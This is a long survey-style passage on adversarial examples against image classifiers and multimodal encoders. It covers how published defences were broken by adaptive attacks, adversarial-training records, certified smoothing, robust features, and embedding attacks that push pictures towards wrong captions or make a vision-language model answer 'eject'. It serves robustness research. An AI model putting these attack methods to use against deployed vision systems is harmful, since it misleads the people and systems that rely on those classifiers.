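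The findings of Gaziv and colleagues and of Veerabadran and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked several networks together and measured people's slight preferences between nearly identical pictures. Gaziv and colleagues attacked one network at a time and recorded which labels people chose, a measure that would miss many small biases.

The disruption was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so time pressure doesn't explain the result either. The result also didn't depend on photographs from the network's usual dataset, since people chose the target category 55% of the time when the starting images were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. People were still harder to sway than networks, and it took about twice as large a perturbation to disrupt them to the same degree as a second robust network.

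This is the best evidence that perturbations can make people misclassify images, but it has an important weakness. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the original photograph's label, yet a perturbation this large may have changed what the picture shows. If unhurried viewers also saw a cat where there had been a dog, "cat" might be the right answer. Giving viewers unlimited time and letting them describe the images freely, rather than choose from nine fixed options, would help show whether they are making mistakes or the pictures have changed.

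Earlier studies in animals gave some evidence that robust networks could find such perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues cite recordings from the primate visual system in which these networks predicted very small image changes that had unexpectedly large effects on neural responses. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) also concerns using image changes to influence neural activity. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) concerns differences between people. It starts from the hypothesis that different people will see different things in images on the boundary between a network's categories. Averaging over participants would conceal these differences.

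In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, the features that swayed people came from a network trained to withstand perturbations of size 3, but an attacker could manipulate those features with a budget of 30. If the original labels still applied, human vision also relies on features that are non-robust at that larger budget. Standard networks would then differ from people partly in degree, giving far more weight to patterns that an attacker can reverse at budgets where people barely respond.

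## Whether defences have removed the vulnerability

Researchers have published many defences for image classifiers, but most of those that reported high robust accuracy later failed against better attacks. Adversarial training is the main exception, and its results have improved slowly. Those results only make sense when compared with the failures, because a defence can block the usual attacks without making a network any more robust.

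### Gradients that mislead the attacker

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails to find nearby adversarial examples when the gradient contains no useful information. For example, a defence called thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row stays the same for pixel values between 0.61 and 0.69, then changes abruptly just above 0.70. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, although a small change to the pixel can still alter the row.

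Thermometer encoding converts each pixel value into a discrete code using a step function, which has no useful gradient. In its original evaluation, the defence kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a version of PGD adapted to the codes, at a budget of about 8/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reduced this to 0%. Its attack ran the real network forwards but replaced the step function with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example.

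Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradients being unusable to attackers. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially. Some defences added randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacks averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence had a reported accuracy of 32.8% on ImageNet. Its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced the accuracy to 0%.

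Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on bad gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Combining it with thermometer encoding lowered that accuracy. The combination's reported accuracy was 80%, but Athalye and colleagues measured 30%, because the network had trained against a weak attack and could not withstand a stronger one.

Several symptoms can reveal the problem:

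- a single gradient step works better than many small ones;
- black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited one does not bring complete success.

The combined defence had shown the second symptom. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Many researchers later treated the absence of these symptoms as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence without these symptoms may still be unsound, because the list does not cover every way gradients can be misleading.

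### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020, but published defences could still be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. In most cases, the defended network was no more robust than a baseline.

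The successful attacks needed no new techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence, without accounting for what the new defence changed. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find an adversarial example. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. Against a defence that looks for suspicious activations, for instance, the attacker can pick a natural image from another class and alter the input until its activations match that image's, which leaves nothing unusual to detect.

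Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests that claim by measuring how well language models can break published image defences by themselves. It describes the task as hard but not intractable for early 2025 models.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to work without adversarial training. They gave a network several copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise and small shifts added. They also took predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves earlier layers' predictions unchanged. A rule called CrossMax combined these predictions so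 that no single layer could dominate.

The reported robust accuracy against AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255, was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Attacks on the network also produced changes that looked like the target class, so its gradients seemed informative.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that both the randomness and CrossMax were hiding useful gradients. They trained the defence with the published code, replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version and transferred the results to the real defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images as they improved the attack:

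| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, transferred from the plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attackers' first version reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, could not reproduce that result. He found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and limited each round to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The perturbation reached about 30/255 after four rounds and could grow to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures above come from the corrected attack. They now save the final images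 and check them with a separate program.

When Fort himself attacked a larger version of the defence within the budget, it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, far below the original 48%. He calls the 20% figure preliminary, and a stronger attack might lower it. Zhang and colleagues could not test the versions with adversarial training because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them, so the 78% and 51% remain unconfirmed.

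Attacks therefore need as much checking as defences, even though a single working attack is enough to break a defence.

### The record of adversarial training

Most comparisons of defences now use RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and restricts which kinds of defence may enter because such a set can overestimate the robustness of some kinds. In a version from about the end of 2020, a network with standard training scored 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Three published defences also scored below 0.3% under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, less than two points below the figure they had reported years earlier. Few other early defences came as close to their original figures.

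Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaderboard's best results as of July 2026. The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 is 75.28%, by a network that is 93.6% accurate without an attack. The following networks show how the figure rose:

| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020, no extra images | 85.29% | 57.14% |
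| WideResNet-70-16, 2020, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry in July 2026 (a 2024 network) | 93.6% | 75.28% |

For ImageNet, the leaderboard uses a smaller budget of 4/255. Its best network scores 62.12% under attack and 78.80% without one. Progress on ImageNet came later. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% at this budget in September, but a month later *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) still presented 38.61% as a new record.

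No network on the leaderboard is newer than 2024. Progress may have stopped, or researchers may just have moved on to other problems and stopped submitting their results.

The two networks from 2020 have the same architecture, but the one trained with extra images was more accurate both with and without an attack. This fits the argument of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more data. The gap they found between robust accuracy on training images and on test images can also widen during training. When this happens through robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Stopping training near the peak limits the loss of test accuracy, and more images let training remain useful for longer.

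CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers began generating more. By 2023, adversarial training on as many as 50 million synthetic images had raised the record accuracy on adversarial images to about 71%.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with standard training. To estimate how much robust training lowers ordinary accuracy, Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 robust networks on the leaderboard with published results for the same or a related architecture. The table gives the average drop, in percentage points, and the scores of the most robust network in each category.

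| Data and budget | Average loss | Best network, no attack | Best network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.6 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 17.5 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These averages are rough because Bunzel took the standard results from earlier publications and did not retrain the networks under identical conditions. For 94 of the networks, nobody had published a standard result for the exact architecture, so he used the result for a related one. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, while the other averages change by half a point or less.

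Making a network robust now reduces its accuracy on unaltered images by less than it used to. Robust CIFAR-10 networks from 2018 averaged about 87% accuracy on these images, compared with about 91% for those from 2024. But some of the newer networks trained on many millions of additional images, which might have improved a standard network too. Comparing them with a standard network trained on only the original 50,000 images can understate the accuracy lost to robustness.

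### Scaling up adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far more data and larger networks could go towards removing the vulnerability on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of varying quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, F, which is zero when generated images match real ones statistically.

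One of the formulas they fitted to the results is

L = A/Nᵖ + B(1 + F)ˢ/D^q + E(1 + F)ᵗ,

where L is a loss that combines errors on unaltered and attacked test images, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. No amount of scaling reduces the third term, but better images do. Even with perfect images (F = 0), a loss of E remains.

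According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. The previous record-holder was therefore too large for its training data. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million. A much larger run, with 500 million training samples, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on images that had not been attacked.

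Further scaling looks unpromising. Even with unlimited perfect data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The best network in the experiments used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends almost a billionfold beyond the tested range. It also assumes that the type of network and training method stay the same, so it is stronger evidence that current methods are inefficient than that 90% is a hard limit.

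To find out where the limit might come from, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

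The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the network's label instead of the original. The rest showed no clear object. The invalid images fail the third condition in the definition of an adversarial example, since the correct answer may have changed.

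Fort similarly reports that two images that fooled the multi-resolution ensemble also fooled a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes. The audience mistook an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain.

The evidence from human raters is weak. All three raters belonged to the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that even the originals are sometimes hard to recognise. The raters were about 25 points more accurate on the originals than on the altered versions, but they still got more than a tenth of the originals wrong, so perhaps a third of their errors on the altered images would have happened without an attack.

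Invalid images explain only a minority of the network's failures. Of the 2,629 images that fooled it, 1,902 still had a label that people could recognise. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%.

The current leaderboard record is only 1.6 points higher than this result. The record-holder uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. For each channel (a group of activations that detect the same pattern), the method finds the average activation over the training set and removes small variations around that average, which leaves an attacker fewer small changes to exploit. The record-holder has the same architecture as the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues and almost the same ordinary accuracy. Because the added operation ignores small changes, its gradient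 could be misleading in the same way as a staircase's. An adaptive attack is therefore a better test of the extra 1.6 points than AutoAttack alone.

### Certified defence by randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within some budget can change the answer, which ends the contest between defences and attacks for that budget. The best-known method is that of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed one, which works as follows:

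1. Make many copies of the input and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy with f.
3. Answer with the most common class.

Suppose that f gives the most common class with probability at least p₁ and every other class with probability at most p₂. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every input within an L2 distance of

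R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

When the input moves a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, by r/σ standard deviations. The share of copies on the right side of the boundary falls fastest if the boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. In the example, 99% of the copies start on the right side of such a boundary, 2.326 standard deviations away. Moving the input by 0.5, or one standard deviation, leaves at least 91% of them there. The share can fall to 50%, and the answer change, only when the input has moved 2.326 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16. Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to predict adversarial examples from errors on noisy inputs.

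The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f itself, and it ensures only that the answer will not change, so the answer can still be wrong. Nobody can calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly for a deep network, so practitioners estimate them from samples, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. At 99.9% confidence, about 690 noisy copies must all receive the same label to establish that p₁ is at least 0.99.

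The noise also makes classification harder, because a standard deviation of 0.5 is half of a pixel's range. Ford and colleagues had found that even a network trained on much weaker noise misclassifies many new noisy images. Less noise would preserve more accuracy, but for the same probabilities the radius shrinks in proportion to the noise.

A guarantee within an L2 radius may not cover small changes measured in other ways. A radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to about 5/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image, but not all changes of 8/255. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius doesn't cover a change of one brightness step (1/255) to every value. It also doesn't cover a small rotation if the resulting change in pixel values has an L2 size above 1.16.

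An attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that makes changes larger than the certified radius but still hard to notice. The altered image then receives its own certificate. The theorem still holds because it guarantees only that images near the altered one receive the same label, even if that label is wrong.

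### Which explanation the record favours

Adversarial training has reduced but not removed the vulnerability of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best network on the leaderboard still gets about a quarter of the images wrong when each pixel value can be changed by up to 8/255 of its full range. People can recognise most of the altered images that such networks get wrong.

Nearly every robust network classifies ordinary photographs less accurately than its standard counterpart. This counts against the view that adversarial examples are only defects in how a network fits its data, since repairing a defect shouldn't reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues and Tsipras and colleagues would expect the loss, because a network that gives up fragile but predictive patterns has less evidence to use.

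At least part of the accuracy lost in robust training comes from a shortage of data. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, more data does not ease the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but extra images raised the 2020 network's accuracy by 5.8 points without an attack and by 8.7 points under one. The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations, in which networks use fragile patterns because they are useful, and learning to do without them takes far more data than learning to use them.

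Slow progress doesn't show which explanation of the weakness is right, because most of them predict it. Larger networks should help if fitting data smoothly takes many parameters, as Bubeck and Sellke's theorem suggests, or if crowded representations cause the weakness. More data should help if robust patterns are hard to learn or if networks overfit. Record-setting defences have often changed the network's size, the data and the training method together, which makes it hard to tell how much each change helped.

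A more informative experiment would be to train standard and robust networks of the same design on the same growing supply of images. If the difference in ordinary accuracy shrank towards zero, the robust networks' lower accuracy would be due mainly to too little data. If the difference levelled off well above zero even as the networks grew, some of the patterns that robust networks don't use would contain information that nothing else in the images provides.

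## What robust training does to learned features

Adversarial training makes a network stop relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. People barely respond to such patterns, so the remaining features might be closer to the ones people use. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, propose treating robustness as a prior, a built-in assumption about what a network should learn. People give the same answer for a photograph and a slightly perturbed copy, so a network trained to do the same resembles them in at least that respect. Several experiments have looked for other similarities.

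### Gradients that resemble objects

A perturbation that fools a standard network usually looks like noise. But when Tsipras and colleagues altered images to raise the loss of an adversarially trained network, recognisable features of a wrong class appeared. Researchers call such a network's gradients perceptually aligned, because following them changes an image in ways that make sense to a person.

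*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses these gradients to steer an image generator. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, while a classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the desired class. A standard classifier's gradient can raise the class score through invisible, meaningless changes, whereas a robust classifier's gradient adds visible features of the class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still uses robust classifiers for guidance. It cites a finding that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, so there is little reason to expect them to be meaningful.

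Adversarial training doesn't directly reward recognisable gradients either. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) explains them with a theoretical result. If a classifier is more robust to steps off the surface on which natural images lie than to steps along it, its gradient has to lie roughly along that surface. Following the gradient then turns one plausible picture into another. However, a plausible change need not involve the object. Replacing a meadow with savannah also moves a picture along the surface, and might change the answer of a network that distinguishes horses from zebras by their surroundings.

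### Rebuilding images from activations

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether images with similar representations also look similar. They altered a source image until its activations nearly matched those of a target image, as Ilyas and colleagues had done to build their robust training set. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image still looked like the source. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it resembled the target whichever source they started from, even when the target's class was not in the training data.

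Small changes to an image can't move a robust network's activations far, but this local robustness doesn't seem enough to explain the result. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the source image could change, they could match a standard network's activations while staying close to the source, but matching a robust network's activations took a change much larger than its training budget. They also increased one activation at a time. In robust networks this added recognisable features, and the same activation produced the same kind of feature in different starting images.

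Most of this evidence consists of example pictures, which don't show how often people would recognise the results. Feather and colleagues tested recognition of images made by a similar procedure, and people often failed to recognise those from the late stages of robust networks.

### Making pictures with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as an image generator. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of its images and drew from it a starting image that had the class's typical colours and layout. They then ran PGD on this image to increase the classifier's score for the class.

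On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images had an Inception score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading purpose-built generator, and 331.9 for real photographs. This score is higher when the images are varied and another classifier labels them confidently. On the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, the robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN, with 36.0 against 7.4. A good explanation from Santurkar and colleagues is that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks, so they may raise the scoring network's confidence without being more realistic.

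The same classifier labels only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, even though it can evidently add convincing features of a class to a picture. Robust features can also belong to the wrong part of the picture. When Santurkar and colleagues trained an L∞-robust network to tell horses from zebras, PGD changed the background instead of the animal.

### Using robust features for new tasks

In transfer learning, which has nothing to do with the transfer of adversarial examples, a network trained on one task serves as the starting point for another. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared standard and robust ImageNet networks on twelve new classification tasks. They either trained only a linear classifier on the network's existing features or retrained the whole network. Four of the twelve tasks show the range of results:

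| New task | Linear classifier: robust | Linear classifier: standard | Whole network: robust | Whole network: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 81.3% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 60.1% | 89.2% | 86.2% |
| Aircraft | 44.2% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Flowers | 92.1% | 91.8% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

With a linear classifier, the robust features did at least slightly better on all twelve tasks, even though robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet itself. Retraining the whole network mostly removed the advantage, and the largest remaining gain was three points.

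The large gains on CIFAR may have more to do with image size than with human-like features. To fit the ImageNet networks, Salman and colleagues enlarged CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels a side. Each pixel became a block of 49, which made the L2 distance between any two images seven times larger. The best training budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks. When the researchers shrank every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it again, the accuracy curves aligned closely. A robust network's features seem to help most when the differences between classes are large compared with its training budget. If two classes differ only in a detail smaller than the budget, adversarial training teaches the network to ignore that detail.

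### Do robust networks converge?

If robust training left only one good set of features to learn, networks of different designs should become more alike. A common measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how strongly two networks' activations vary together across images. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, explains that CKA can make networks appear similar when they use different features. One network might detect cats by their ears and another by their tails, but most pictures of cats contain both, so the networks' activations would still vary together.

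Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, compared networks on inverted images. To make one, they altered a picture of, say, a toucan until a network's activations matched those for a picture of a cat. If that network uses only tails to recognize cats, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and a second network that looks for ears should not respond to it. Nine standard ImageNet architectures had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.67 on ordinary images and a much lower one on inverted images. More robust networks were more similar on inverted images. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a similar method at the same time and also found that adversarial training made different architectures more similar on CIFAR-10.

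Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, confirmed part of this. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets tested. On ordinary images, it rose clearly on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet only one of four similarity measures showed a significant trend. The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. Lower accuracy may explain part of this, since networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike.

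Robust networks thus have more features in common with each other than standard networks do, but these could be features that people don't use. Studies using sparse dictionaries of activations haven't yet settled whether they are. Gorton and Lewis report less superposition after adversarial training, as does Elimadi, while Bereska and colleagues found that the number of features can rise or fall. Less overlap should make features easier to separate, but people may still be unable to interpret them.

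### What robust networks label confidently

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the samples fill:

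d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along their i-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 10.

The dimension d is about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, but it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks tested. Most samples looked like noise, even for robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, recognisable samples appeared only for the classes with the fewest dimensions, such as deer (80), dog (133) and horse (140). A network with 43% robust accuracy had no recognisable samples.

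Salvatore and colleagues argue that excess dimensions cause adversarial examples. The correlation they found is weaker evidence than it appears, because a standard network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise. Its samples keep nearly all of the noise's dimensions, so d is partly another measure of vulnerability. But the unrecognisable samples are a problem for the idea that robust networks have human concepts. Santurkar and colleagues produced more convincing pictures, but they started from the typical colours and layout of the class. Without that starting point, even a very robust network is often confident about noise.

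### When the answer should change

Robust networks can also fail in the opposite way to standard ones. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a small change gives the image a different true class, but the network's answer stays the same. (Despite the name, this is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.)

Suppose a network must tell the letter C from the letter O in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The letters are white lines (value 1), one pixel thick, on a black background (value 0). People read a C as an O once every pixel in its gap is at least half bright. If the gap is 16 pixels long, closing it takes an L2 change of √16 × 0.5 = 2, so a perturbation budget of 1.5 can't turn the C into an O. If the gap is only 4 pixels long, a change of √4 × 0.5 = 1 is enough. The images within 1.5 of this C then include real Os, and a network that is perfectly robust within that distance labels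 them "C".

Reducing the budget to 0.9 would prevent this error, but it would leave the network unprotected against larger harmless changes. A faint haze that brightens 700 background pixels by 0.1 has an L2 size of 0.1 × √700 ≈ 2.6, and anyone can still read the letter. A budget large enough to cover the haze would also allow changes that close both gaps. No L2 budget suits this task, because the harmless haze has a larger L2 size than the change that turns a C into an O.

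*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding a better measure of distance between images is as hard as classifying them. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, because each new image could be given the label of the nearest example.

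Choosing a norm and a budget therefore builds in one human judgement, that changes of this kind and size don't matter. It doesn't supply the concept of a C, which includes the fact that a few pixels in the gap matter more than hundreds in the background.

### Turning a 3 into a 5

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that robust networks are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits. Their attack searched for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved each digit towards that image within a limit on the size of the change. Changing only 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them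 agreed on a new label.

With an L∞ budget of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of digits, and one researcher's hand edits within the same budget succeeded in 88% of attempts. At a budget of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21% of digits. On the images at this smaller budget whose class had changed for people, a standard network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did.

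Another test used a certified network, which was proven to give the original label at least 87% of the time under any change of up to 0.4. On the automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which people often no longer consider right after the change.

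These results are compatible with the inversion experiments. Engstrom and colleagues found that large differences between images show up in a robust network's activations, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the network's predicted label changes within a perturbation budget. The activations could change when a 3 is turned into a 5 even if the predicted label stays the same.

Such rigid networks are still accurate on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features, which predict the dataset's labels even under large perturbations but don't define the class. In the standard digit collection, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, though many other shapes could have as many. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made such features harder to use and brought the networks' answers closer to people's.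 But networks trained this way to resist large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

The budget common for photographs, 8/255, is far smaller than 0.4, so invariance should be a smaller problem there, but it still occurs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was invisible. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that some altered images no longer fit their original labels. Robust accuracy is still measured against those labels, so a network that ignored the changes would have scored higher.

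## Whether larger and newer models still have the weakness

Most of the classifiers described so far are small by current standards, and each sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Newer models are much larger and learn from more varied data, and some reason at length before they answer. Researchers have tested whether any of these three changes removes the weakness, but the newest models in the experiments below date from 2025, so the results don't cover models released in 2026.

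### Moving an image towards the wrong caption

Many newer systems learn from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Training moves the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together and those of unrelated ones further apart. To classify a photograph, the system compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

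PGD works on these encoders too, with a different loss. To bring a picture x close to an unrelated caption t, the attacker minimises

1 − cos(embedding of x + δ, embedding of t),

where cos is the cosine similarity. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, did this to 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two encoders that also handle sound. The table gives the average similarity between photograph and label, and how often the system chose that label.

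| Photograph and label | ImageBind: similarity | ImageBind: chosen | AudioCLIP: similarity | AudioCLIP: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unaltered, attacker's label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Budget 1/255, attacker's label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Budget 4/255, attacker's label | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Budget 16/255, attacker's label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

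A real photograph is not very similar even to its own label, so an attacker can make it much more similar to a wrong one. Changing each pixel value by a single brightness step makes a photograph about twice as similar to a wrong label as it normally is to the right one.

The attack also affects any program that takes its input from the encoder, including programs the attacker has never seen. Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to make new pictures from the embeddings of the altered photographs. A separate classifier gave the attacker's label to 64% of these pictures, but correctly labelled only 42% of the pictures made from unaltered photographs. When the same classifier was given the altered photographs themselves, it chose the original label 77% of the time and never the attacker's. The perturbation therefore misled the encoder and the generator that relied on it, but not the separate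 classifier.

Compressing the images as JPEG files before encoding them cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When the attack was adapted to the compression, it succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which a generative model rebuilds each input several times and the system takes the consensus. This reportedly reduces the attack's success rate on ImageBind to near zero. Since JPEG compression gave little protection against an adapted attack, the important test of this defence is whether it can resist an attack designed for it.

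Models that answer in free text give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for. In the traffic-light experiment described earlier, NVIDIA's engineers also made PaliGemma 2 answer "eject", a reply that the designers of a driving system may not have planned for.

### Where transfer fails

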